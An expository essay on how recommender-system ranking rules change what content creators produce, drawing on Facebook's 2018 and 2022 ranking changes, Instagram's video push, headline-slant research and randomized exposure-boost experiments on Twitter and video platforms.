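# How recommender systems change what content creators make

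## How can choosing among existing items change what gets made?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that scores a platform's items for each user and decides which ones that user sees and in what order. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, X and TikTok, the sidebar of YouTube and the rows of films on Netflix. The posts, videos and films themselves come from creators, who may be private people, companies, newspapers, politicians or, increasingly, computer programs. The catalogue is the set of items available for recommendation at a given time.

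Creators can see how well their items do and adjust what they make next. If a columnist's angry post reaches a hundred thousand people and a careful one reaches two hundred, the columnist may well write next week's post differently. The catalogue then changes, even though the recommender only picked from it. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that creators compete to appear in recommendations, so the rule for choosing recommendations also shapes creators' incentives. They add that most of the simulators engineers use to develop recommenders treat the content on the platform as fixed.

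### How a feed is built

A large platform holds far too many items to score them all each time someone opens the app, so the work goes in stages. X publishes code for its "For You" feed, and the description that X (2026) released with it in May gives the order of events. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, the latter found by matching posts to the user's past behaviour. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For each post that is left, a neural network estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, report it, and so on through a list of possible actions. The score is a weighted sum of those estimates:

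score(user, post) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | user, post)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as lowering the score of the fifth post in a row by the same author, the system selects the posts with the highest scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of a later release of the code, reports that out of a few thousand candidates, 50 remain after ranking and 35 appear on the screen.

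The weights matter a great deal. In the version that Social Media Today reported on, copying a post's link counted for about 20 points, a reply for about 5, and a like for a fortieth of a copied link, which makes half a point. Take two posts with invented probabilities. A user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a provocation and a 4% chance of replying, so it scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. The provocation goes first, though the user is less than half as likely to like it. No term in the sum measures hostility, or quality for that matter. (The weights multiply predictions about one viewer and not running totals, so it would be wrong to read them as "one reply equals ten likes". As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, rare actions get large weights partly because their probabilities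 are so small.)

X is unusual in publishing its code, but most platforms use a similar formula, which is mainly a weighted sum of predicted interactions, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). Platforms differ in their ranking objective, the quantity the recommender is built to raise. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Facebook's objective combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments; YouTube's is expected watch time; and TikTok's appears to combine likes, comments and play time, with a strong signal from whether people watch to the end. All of these are forms of engagement, meaning recorded user actions on an item.

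Engagement is a practical target because it gives a platform feedback on every post in the feed. The platform may care about its revenue in three years' time, but that goal doesn't help it choose which post to show someone now. Engagement is also close to what the platform sells. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that session length, engagement and return visits are all proxies for attention that companies can offer to advertisers.

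Research rankers can be even simpler. The one in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) adds up six features, including the age of a post, how well its topics match the user's, and how often the user has liked or commented on its creator's work. Like X's published formula, it scores a post for a user now and has no term for what creators will post next month.

### Why creators care where they rank

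Creators get exposure from a recommender system, meaning how often users see them or their items. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) defines a creator's exposure as the probability, averaged over users, that the algorithm shows a user that creator's item rather than a rival's. These probabilities add up to one across creators, so a creator can gain exposure only if others lose it.

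Having an item in the catalogue therefore does little for its creator unless people see it. Even when feeds held only posts from accounts people followed, order mattered because people stopped scrolling before the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds.

Some creators earn money from exposure. YouTube pays them roughly in proportion to views, as Hron and colleagues note, though most earn very little and a few popular channels draw most of the traffic. Those few have the strongest motive and the best tools to get exposure, which is a reason to expect the videos people actually watch to respond to these incentives more than the average upload does. Other creators want votes, a following they can use later, or approval in the form of likes and replies, so exposure can motivate them without any advertising money. The Knight First Amendment Institute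 essay on recommendation algorithms cites evidence that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention.

Exposure also varies widely among a single creator's items, which gives creators who depend on a few hits good reason to study them. The same essay cites a 2022 analysis in which the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos received 76% of its views, and the most watched video had on average 64 times the views of the account's median video. On YouTube, the figures were 73% and 40 times.

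Creators have become more dependent on the ranking as feeds have changed. On a platform where people see what they subscribe to, a creator can build up subscribers and count on reaching them. Where an algorithm finds a new audience for each post, subscribers matter much less, and a change in the formula can wipe out a creator whose speciality has lost its value. No large platform works purely this way, but the Knight essay describes Facebook and Instagram as moving towards it under pressure from TikTok.

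### From ranking to new content

The most familiar way ranking changes what gets made is that creators try things, look at the numbers and do more of what worked. Popular YouTube channels have detailed statistics on who watched, how viewers arrived and what kept them engaged. Hron and colleagues argue that, with money at stake, such creators will optimise by trial and error even though they cannot see inside the algorithm. Creators therefore move towards what they believe the ranking favours, and they may be wrong. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, cites earlier research on YouTube creators who adjust their work blindly in the hope that the algorithm will favour it.

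Creators on X can do less guessing, because some of the ranking code is public. One user, Peter Mick, reads every release with the help of an AI model and posts the practical lessons. In late 2026, his *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reported that X had begun to label posts that push people to reply and that, according to X, a labelled post gets no ranking credit for its predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the final setting was turned on, because it was not in the public code, but he still told readers that real conversation is safe and that fishing for replies may hurt them. A creator who takes that advice changes what they post before the new rule has affected any of their posts. This single example shows how the information spreads, but not how many people act on it.

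Content can also shift without any creator changing style, because creators who do well have the means and motive to make more, while those who find no audience stop. *Recommender Ecosystems*, by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, gives a small example with two creators and eight users. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and the recommender sends each user to the closer match. A creator who gets fewer than four users in a period leaves, so the second creator leaves after one period. From then on all eight users get the first creator, who suits three of them badly. The catalogue shrank by half even though every recommendation was the best available for the user who received it.

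The recommender could have avoided this loss. One of the five users in the example is nearly indifferent between the two creators, and if it had sent that user to the second, both creators would have had four and both would have stayed. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that the example assumes a lot, including a recommender that knows everyone's tastes and creators with no rival platform to go to. The example shows only that ranking can change the catalogue, even if no creator ever thinks about the ranking.

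Recommenders also affect what gets made through imitation, because creators watch one another as well as their own statistics and soon copy formats that work for others. Newcomers who open an app to find out what people post there see a sample that the ranking has already tilted towards engagement, so they can learn what gets engagement before any of their own posts has succeeded or failed.

These routes produce different patterns. With learning, the same people post different things. With exit and entry, different people are posting, but each posts what they always did. With imitation, a format spreads among people who had no success with it themselves. A study that follows a fixed panel of established creators will detect learning but can miss much of the rest. Formal models mostly treat creators as players in a game and tend to assume a strategic version of learning.

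### Selection effect and supply effect

Changing a ranking affects what users see both directly and indirectly. The direct effect, called the selection effect, is the change that occurs when the catalogue stays the same. The indirect effect, called the supply effect, is the further change that occurs because creators alter the catalogue in response to the ranking.

In a made-up example, 20% of the posts in a platform's catalogue are hostile, and the feed shows posts at random, so it is also 20% hostile. The platform then switches to ranking by engagement, which makes each hostile post twice as likely to appear as any other post. In every hundred posts, the 20 hostile ones now count as 40, against 80 for the others, so the feed becomes 33% hostile (40 out of 120). Creators notice, and over the following months, through some mix of learning, exit and imitation, the catalogue becomes 40% hostile.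 The 40 hostile posts in each hundred then count as 80, against 60 for the others, so the feed becomes 57% hostile (80 out of 140).

| | Hostile share of catalogue | Hostile share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20% | 20% |
| Ranking by engagement, same catalogue | 20% | 33% |
| Same ranking, after creators respond | 40% | 57% |

Selection accounts for about 13 points of the rise and supply for about 24. The ranking rule is the same in the last two rows. Selection alone could have produced a 57% hostile feed from the original catalogue only if the rule had favoured hostile posts by more than five to one. Anyone who looked at the final feed and assumed the catalogue had not changed would therefore greatly overestimate how strongly the rule favours hostile posts.

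The split depends on which effect is counted first. If the catalogue had gone from 20% to 40% under random ordering, the feed would have risen by 20 points, and the switch to engagement ranking would then have added 17. Counting selection first matches the order of events, because the platform changes the rule before creators respond. More importantly, the size of the creators' response is an assumption. If they had moved the catalogue only to 22%, the supply effect would have been under 3 points. A real catalogue also changes for other reasons, such as an election, and the supply effect includes only the change that the ranking caused.

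On real platforms, the effect on selection is much easier to observe than the effect on supply. A study described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared each user's "Following" feed, which draws on accounts they chose, with their algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that matched them. This is good evidence about selection, but the comparison can't show an effect on supply, because both feeds drew on posts that people had already written. If years of engagement ranking had made the whole platform angrier, the anger would appear in both feeds.

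It is often hard to tell whether a recommender is selecting among existing items or changing what creators make. The Knight essay on recommendation algorithms observed that videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after the platform dropped its limit on length, and suggested this might be because people more often watch short videos to the end, which counts heavily in the ranking. The ranking may have been picking short videos out of a varied catalogue, or creators may have learned that short videos reach more people and stopped making long ones. The feed would look much the same in either case, but changing the ranking formula would bring long videos back immediately only in the first, because in the second there would be few left to show.

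With a fixed catalogue, a recommender can only choose among existing posts, so the most hostile feed it could assemble is made up of the most hostile posts already written. Once creators respond to how it scores posts, they write posts that nobody would otherwise have written. The recommender can therefore influence what gets made as well as what gets shown, even if its scoring formula contains no representation of creators or what they might do.

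## What have creators changed when ranking rules changed?

Large platforms change their rules often. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) lists 399 policy announcements by Facebook and its parent company Meta between 2016 and 2025. For a few of the bigger changes, there is some record of what news outlets and political parties posted before and after. These are professional organisations with staff who track how their posts perform, so the results may not apply to people who post as a hobby.

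### How creators work out what the ranking rewards

Creators can respond only to rules they know about or have guessed. They learn from their own statistics and from trial and error. They also swap notes on what seems to get views, a habit researchers call "algorithmic gossip". According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how users try to shape their recommendations, people form "folk theories" about how an algorithm works and revise them with experience.

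Creators rarely have a way to test their theories about how ranking works, and some of those theories may be wrong. For example, some creators pin an offensive comment to the top of the thread, where every visitor sees it, a practice known as the pin of shame. Creators interviewed for *The Pin of Shame* (2025) often believed that negative comments lead the algorithm to show a post to more people, and some pinned abuse partly for that reason, despite the distress it could cause them. *The Pin of Shame* did not check this belief against any real feed. The belief is plausible for a formula like X's, which has no term for hostility, but a correct theory can become wrong when the platform changes its weights.

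Creators may also not act on their beliefs about the algorithm. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) surveyed 584 creators about how they would respond to a hateful comment on their post. The creators rated each of the three responses for safety, for the impression it would make on their audience and for how the algorithm would treat it, and then said how likely they were to choose it. They thought replying would help them most with the algorithm and deleting would help least. Their views about safety and their public image predicted what they said they would do, but their beliefs about the algorithm did not.

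The survey and the interviews don't quite contradict each other. The survey was about hate speech, where safety matters a great deal, and the same creators might still choose a topic or a time to post based on what they think the algorithm promotes. The survey also measured intentions in a hypothetical situation. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which creators attribute their choices to the algorithm.

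Outside audits could replace some of creators' guesswork about ranking. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* measured how the rate of commenting on a post relates to its rank in Reddit's r/popular feed, and suggests that creators could use such findings. But while comments can raise a post's rank, a high rank also brings in comments, so a creator who relies on the correlation to raise a post's rank could be disappointed.

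Creators may act on an announcement before the new rule affects them, or take months to notice an unannounced change. Both complicate before-and-after studies, which need a date for the rule change.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would put more weight on interaction between friends and family and less on content that people watch passively. He cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, users were writing fewer posts of their own, and the company feared they would eventually leave.

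Facebook's new goal was "meaningful social interactions", which it measured with points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Before these adjustments, a post with only 300 likes would earn 300 points. A post with 20 likes, 20 angry faces and 10 significant comments would earn 20 + 100 + 300 = 420 points from a sixth as many interactions.

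Facebook's ranking once gave an angry-face reaction as much weight as a heart. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising Washington Post reporting, describes an employee who asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. When Facebook eventually cut the reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. These results describe what users saw, so they don't separate the selection effect from any change in what creators posted.

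By Facebook's measures, the 2018 change partly worked. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Many publishers lost readers. The data firm Comscore found that traffic fell between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018 by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for its local forums.

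In the autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about the new ranking. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that the ranking also favoured junk science and gross images. He based these claims on BuzzFeed's own numbers and on how rival publishers' posts were doing, which publishers also use to find formats to copy.

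Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to rely on such attacks, but that in the end "you use what works". The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

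The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate, which Facebook's researchers recorded and journalists later published. Nobody has published a count of the party's posts. A party that has become more negative may want to blame an algorithm, and a publisher that has lost traffic has an interest in getting the rule changed. The Journal's owner, News Corp, had a commercial agreement to supply news through Facebook, as the article discloses. But it is embarrassing for a party to admit that it has become much more negative, and parties in several countries told Facebook similar things. The company's data scientists took the reports seriously enough to warn their managers.

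The dates also don't fit the story neatly. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, said that political videos began performing worse in mid-2017, months before the announcement. In Spain, a security firm found that the share of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made Spanish politics angrier under any ranking.

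Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Both statements can be true even if the Polish party did exactly what it said. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw the ranking, responded more directly, saying that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

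The evidence that the rewards changed is stronger. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) used Meta's records of how often users with different political leanings saw and shared links between 2017 and 2019. After the update, a reshare was much more likely to reach people with similar politics to the sharer, and engagement moved from reliable mainstream outlets towards unreliable ones. Divisive articles also gained engagement, though Shaw trusts this result less because a language model assigned the divisiveness scores. Shaw did not study what the outlets produced, but the data suggest that the parties and publishers were right when they said the platform had begun to reward divisive material more.

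### How Facebook has ranked politics since

Facebook reversed parts of the change slowly. In the spring of 2020, it stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed doing the same for other posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it reduced meaningful social interactions by much.

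Stepanov and Gupta's public log, *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), records the later steps. Facebook began testing ways to show less political content in February 2021. In August it expanded tests that gave less weight to whether someone was likely to comment on or share a political post, and warned publishers that their traffic might fall. It applied the change worldwide in July 2022, and in 2023 it said it was still moving away from engagement towards signals based on user surveys.

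In January 2025 Meta began treating political posts more like any other kind. It may now recommend them from accounts a user doesn't follow, though users can choose to see less, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025. The 2018 point system is no longer in use. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a system that narrows the posts from a user's friends, pages and groups to about 500, then makes many predictions about each, including whether the user will scroll past it or follow a link and stay on the other site. For posts from strangers, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions such as whether the user will dismiss the post or spend longer looking at it. Since October 2026 users have also been able to add or remove interests by typing a request (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language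 algorithm controls*).

When Facebook demoted news and exposure collapsed, the 40 American news organisations studied by Talaga and colleagues did not cut back on posting, and some posted more. In the 5.2 million posts the researchers collected, reactions to news posts fell by about 78% on average between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to pages run by shops, sports leagues and entertainment companies rose. From 2016 to early 2025, the number of news posts in a week had almost no relation to the number of reactions each one received.

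Most of the audience response disappeared, but outlets kept posting. This is not very surprising, since a newspaper has already written the article and posting a link to it takes almost no effort. Counting posts also can't show whether outlets worded them differently.

### Headlines in print and online

In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) studies wording by matching headlines and posts from 11 major American newspapers between 2017 and 2024. Newspapers often give one article two headlines, one for print and one for the web and Facebook. Facebook's ranking affects only the online one, so the print headline shows roughly what the editors would have written without Facebook in mind.

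To measure slant, Shen scored phrases by how much more often one party uses them in Congress. Negative scores lean Democratic and positive ones Republican. The method is crude for text as short as a headline. The New York Times ran one article online as "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", which scores −7.17, and in print as "Dismantling the Care Act", which scores zero, though many readers would find "dismantling" the more loaded word. A separate language model scored each headline's sentiment, or how positive or negative it sounds.

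Shen scored 405,712 matched pairs of print and online headlines for slant, and about 90% of the pairs had equal scores. Only the online headline had any slant in about 22,600 pairs, and only the print headline did in about 6,600. Online headlines were therefore more partisan overall, but the difference comes from a minority of articles.

The test of the ranking centres on July 19, 2022, when Facebook announced the worldwide rollout of its change to political content. Shen estimated this equation for the weeks on either side, where s is the slant of the Facebook post and p is the slant of the print headline:

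|s − p| = outlet effect + date effect + b₀|p| + b₁(after × |p|) + error

The left side is the gap between the two versions. On the right, |p| is a proxy for how political the story is, and b₁ measures how the gap on more political stories changed after the announcement. With three weeks on each side, b₀ was 0.714 and b₁ was −0.304. Each extra point of print slant was therefore associated with a gap 0.71 points larger before the announcement and 0.41 points larger after it, a fall of 43%. With four weeks on each side, the fall was 31%. Neither sentiment nor the number of posts changed detectably.

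In additional regressions, Shen replaced the gap with the slant of the post itself. Each extra point of print slant went with 0.34 points of slant in the post before the announcement and 0.62 after it. Posts for stories with strongly slanted print headlines therefore moved closer to print by picking up more of its slant. This doesn't support Shen's conclusion that newspapers became more moderate once Facebook stopped rewarding partisan posts. The date effects absorb any shift common to all posts, so we can't tell from these figures whether the average post became more or less partisan. The best explanation may be one that Shen also gives, that rewriting a headline for Facebook takes effort and editors did less of it when they expected fewer people to see the result.

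The announcement also doesn't mark a clear start to the change, because Stepanov and Gupta record that Facebook had been testing lower weights for comments and shares since the previous August and had expanded the tests in May. Still, average views per post fell by about 27,000 from roughly 100,000 around the announcement. The share of viewers who commented or shared stayed about the same, so a sudden change in readers' tastes is an unlikely cause. Randomly chosen dates with no announcement showed no similar effect. The study covers 11 newspapers and a few weeks of news, so it is decent evidence that outlets adjust their wording to what they expect from the ranking, but weaker evidence of how much they adjust it.

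Shen then built a structural model, which is a set of equations for how each party makes decisions, with values estimated from the data. A user's interest in engaging with a post is

W = quality + α(s − λ)² − β(s − μ)²

where λ is the outlet's usual slant and μ is the user's own position. Users like surprise (α) and dislike posts far from their own views (β). The recommender's score has the same two slant terms with weights of its own, α̂ and β̂, plus a term for expected engagement, ζ log(1 + eᵂ). Newspapers choose whether to push each headline left, push it right or leave it alone, depending on the views and engagement they expect and the cost of the change. The estimates suggest that newspapers care about views and hardly at all about engagement as such.

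With the estimates in hand, Shen could switch off parts of the recommender and calculate how the newspapers would respond:

| Change to the recommender | Reduction in removable extra slant |
|---|---|
| No slant weights of its own (α̂ = β̂ = 0) | 90% |
| No weight on engagement (ζ = 0) | 16% |
| Neither | 100% |

These percentages are shares of the largest reduction in slant possible in the model, not of all the slant in online news. The 100% follows from how the model is set up, because newspapers that want only views have no reason to add slant once it doesn't affect views.

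Shen also concludes that Facebook's algorithm roughly tripled the return on slanted content compared with users' own preferences, but the model's formula doesn't seem to support that. Most of Shen's tripling comes from ζ, which is about 2.2, yet a small rise in W raises the engagement term by only ζ times the probability that a viewer engages. In the weeks before the announcement, posts drew about 3.4 comments and shares per thousand views. At that rate, the engagement term adds less than 1% of users' own response to slant, and nearly all the amplification comes from α̂ and β̂, as the 90% figure suggests. Shen inferred those weights from which posts got views. They don't imply that Facebook had a setting for ideology, and Shen allows that they could reflect errors in how the system predicts engagement.

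The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a platform could achieve. Facebook said it changed the weight on comments and shares in 2022, and changing that weight has the smaller effect in the model.

### Instagram's push for video

Format is easier to measure than slant because a post either contains a video or it doesn't. In *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, Bauer and Soulié (2025) studied 23,283 Instagram posts by 20 French newspapers and magazines between February 2022 and April 2023. On May 3, 2022, Instagram announced a test of a more immersive feed that favoured video. On June 30, it said it would turn videos under 15 minutes into Reels, its short-video format. Users protested under the slogan "Make Instagram Instagram Again", with support from Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner, and in late July Instagram said it would reconsider.

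Bauer and Soulié compared likes and comments on video posts with those on picture posts, before and after May 3. They report that video gained 45% relative to pictures, but their estimate is a coefficient of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a rise of about 57%. Pictures drew more engagement than videos throughout, about twice as much at the start and 1.67 times as much at the end. Most of video's relative gain had faded by November.

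The outlets responded by making more video. The share of their posts with video rose by an estimated five percentage points. The paper describes this as a 5% increase, but the outcome is itself a share and the coefficient is 0.05. In the raw averages, the share rose from 22% before May to 29% after. Five points is an increase of nearly a quarter from that 22% base. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since it falls to three points with controls for the previous week's posts instead of the previous day's.

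The new videos mostly added to the outlets' existing output. By the end of the period, the outlets were posting nearly twice as many videos and about the same number of pictures as at the start. Eight outlets, including Le Monde, Elle and Paris Match, increased the share of video in their posts from 18% to 34%, while the share at the other twelve barely changed.

Apart from a few weeks in May and June, the rise appears only from September, four months after the announcement and more than a month after Instagram said it would reconsider. Bauer and Soulié attribute the delay to learning. Because video costs more to make, an outlet might sensibly wait to see whether it is worthwhile. If so, several of these newspapers built up their video output just before the extra engagement disappeared.

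The study has no comparison group for production, because Instagram changed the feed for everyone. Publishers everywhere were turning to short video at the time, partly because of TikTok. The months before the announcement also included a French presidential election and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which may have affected how much video newspapers posted. A slow rise that begins in September could be a delayed response to Instagram's change or part of the wider shift to short video. Separating the two would require outlets that the change didn't reach, or an experiment that gave randomly chosen creators extra exposure.

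### Shorter songs

Musicians face a payment rule as well as a ranking. Spotify counts a play after 30 seconds of listening and divides royalties mainly by number of plays, so a two-minute song earns as much per play as a six-minute one. Dan Kopf reported in Quartz in 2019 that the average song on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, shortened from 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 to about 3 minutes 30 seconds in 2018.

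Streaming cannot be the whole explanation for shorter songs and introductions. Hits were short in the 1960s, when one side of a single held only a few minutes of music. They grew longer until around 1990 and had begun to shrink again before streaming was common. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin studied 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average time before the singing starts fell from more than 20 seconds to about 5. That decline was well under way when Spotify reached the United States in 2011.

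The payment rule and the ranking would also have slightly different effects. Payment per play favours songs that are short overall, since listeners can fit more of them into an hour. It gives less reason to shorten an introduction, except to keep people listening past the thirtieth second. A recommender that counts early skips against a song would favour a quick start, without particularly penalising long songs. Both songs and their introductions have become shorter, so these trends don't help much in separating the two causes. Chart averages are also harder to interpret because the Hot 100 began to count YouTube plays in 2013. Part of the fall in length may come from different songs reaching the chart, which is closer to a selection effect than to a change in how anyone writes music.

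The clearest evidence that payment affects track length comes from white noise and similar recordings. In 2023 Spotify complained that some suppliers were cutting these tracks short to collect more plays from people who leave them on for hours, and it announced that the tracks would have to last at least two minutes to earn royalties. Artistic fashion is unlikely to explain why they were shortened. For ordinary songs, a longer-running trend explains part of the change and payment per play probably adds to it, but no good evidence isolates the effect of the ranking.

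### Format, tone, topic and length

The evidence is strongest for changes in format. Researchers can count videos without relying on anyone's memory or on a language model, and the French outlets made more of them after the reward went up. There was no comparison group, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is next strongest for changes in headline wording, where the comparison is better but the measure is noisier.

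The evidence on tone is mixed. Parties in several countries said they became more negative after Facebook increased the reward for provoking comments in 2018, while American newspapers showed no change in sentiment when Facebook reduced that reward for political posts in 2022. These findings are compatible, because the two changes were opposite and a party's campaign staff can turn to attacks more freely than a newspaper can change the tone of the day's news. Creators may also learn a successful style quickly and give it up slowly, but a few weeks of headlines are too short to tell.

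Beyond Peretti's email and what the parties told Facebook, there is little evidence on whether creators changed topics. The news organisations that lost most of their reactions after 2021 kept posting news, which suggests that established outlets don't easily change their subject. A new creator without a newsroom or a reputation to protect might switch within a week, but none of these studies followed such creators.

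## Do experiments show that exposure changes production, and what do they miss?

A platform can avoid the main weakness of before-and-after studies by changing conditions for randomly chosen creators and leaving the rest alone. If the groups are large, any later difference in what they post is very likely due to the change. Three large field experiments have used this method. Two gave creators a bigger audience, and the third changed whose videos creators saw.

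### Bigger audiences on Twitter and a video platform

In September 2021 Twitter, now X, ran an experiment on about 4.87 million users who posted at least once between September 2 and 17. For a third of them, Twitter multiplied the ranking score of their tweets by 16, so the tweets appeared more often and higher in other people's feeds. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) compares what these users and the rest did in the two weeks after the boost ended. Users didn't see how many people had been shown their tweets, so they could notice the boost only through likes, retweets and replies.

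Boosted users received an average of 724 of these engagements during the boost, compared with 269 for the control group. Over the next two weeks, users in the control group wrote an average of 38.3 tweets and boosted users wrote 0.66 more, a rise of 1.7%. The data are consistent with a rise of anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.2%. Boosted users also spent 1% more time on Twitter and engaged with other people's tweets about 1.9% more.

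The average response to the boost is low partly because most boosted users got little extra engagement. The boost increased engagement by 170%, but a small number of accounts received most of the increase. The median user received 8 engagements in both groups, and at the 75th percentile the figure was 46 with the boost and 40 without it.

Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated the effect of one additional engagement, allowing it to vary with a user's past activity. Popular users may post more for many reasons, so the researchers used only the differences in engagement caused by the random boost. Each additional engagement led users to spend an average of 8.4 more seconds on Twitter and write 0.042 more tweets. The 1% of users who responded most spent 2.36 more minutes on Twitter per engagement, compared with 0.12 minutes for everyone else. These users tended to have older accounts but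 to use Twitter on fewer days, so a little attention may bring back people who were losing interest.

Multiplying these estimates by the number of extra engagements overstates the effect. At 0.042 tweets each, 456 extra engagements would produce about 19 extra tweets, but the boosted group wrote less than one extra. Presumably the accounts that gained thousands of likes responded much less to each one than the accounts that gained a few.

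Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, report an experiment that produced a larger increase in exposure. It ran from March 18 to April 1, 2022, on an unnamed short-video platform in Asia, with about 960,000 creators who had fewer than a thousand followers. About 99% of the platform's creators have followings that small. The platform gave half of the creators in the experiment more weight in the ranking, and they received 265.65% more exposure than the other half.

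The boosted creators uploaded 5.87% more videos during those two weeks, with a plausible range of roughly 3.5% to 8.3%. Those who posted at all did so on 2.9% more days and replied to comments on their own videos 37% more often. The boosted group also gained almost four times as many new followers.

The more popular of these small creators made up under 1% of the sample but drew 79% of its views. Hu and colleagues report a stronger effect on this group, who added more videos each than the other creators did. But they already posted far more, so their output rose by only about 3%, against about 6% for the rest.

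### How much more, and more of what?

Dividing 5.87% by 2.6565 gives about 2.2% more videos for each 100% rise in exposure. If creators respond to proportional rather than absolute changes in exposure, a better figure is 3.1% per doubling, since 3.66 times the exposure is 1.87 doublings. Either way, a creator who makes 50 videos a year would make one or two more if their audience doubled. On Twitter, users posted about 1% more tweets for each 100% rise in engagement, but that figure covers tweets posted after the boost ended, when the extra attention had presumably gone too.

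Both experiments are good evidence that attention works as a reward for posting, but neither measured whether it changes what people post. Hu and colleagues found that boosting had no clear effect on the rate at which viewers liked or commented on videos, and they take this to mean that quality held up. But a creator could switch from cooking to insults and keep the same like rate. The boost also brought in new viewers, who may have been a worse match for the videos, so a steady like rate could hide an improvement in quality. Only 19% of the creators posted during the experiment, and the like rates cover only those creators, a group whose makeup the boost may have changed.

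Even a careful record of topics and tone might have shown little, because both platforms boosted everything that creators in the boosted group posted, whether kind or cruel. When a platform changes its ranking rule, some kinds of post gain exposure and others lose it, which gives creators a reason to switch. To test that, a platform would have to boost only some of a creator's posts, chosen by their content.

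Creators do seem to adapt when they can tell which post worked. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites research by Gurjar and colleagues on users who suddenly became popular. These users posted more often and made their content more like the posts that had made them popular. Their popularity wasn't randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the two boosts, but it bears more directly on the kind of content creators make.

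Whether creators post more or post different things matters a great deal for the catalogue. In the invented example of a platform that switches from random order to engagement ranking, each hostile post gains two thirds in exposure and every other post loses a sixth. If all creators changed only how much they posted, by 3.1% for each doubling of exposure, the hostile share of the catalogue would rise from 20% to about 20.5%, compared with the 40% assumed in the example. To reach 40%, creators would have to change what they make, many would have to join or leave, or the response would have to grow well beyond what can be measured in two weeks.

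### Hiding some of the stars

A recommender can also influence creators through what it shows them as viewers. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, with an experiment on another large video platform ("Platform V") from January 8 to 15, 2021. The platform randomly picked 15% of its most popular creators (the top 0.3%), hid these creators' videos from a random tenth of its users, and left another tenth's feeds unchanged. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from the two groups who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month.

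The typical popularity of the creators in treated users' feeds fell by about 26%. Treated users spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their own videos drew about as many likes, comments and shares as the control group's, and they ended the week with about as many followers, so growth in their own audience does not explain the extra uploads.

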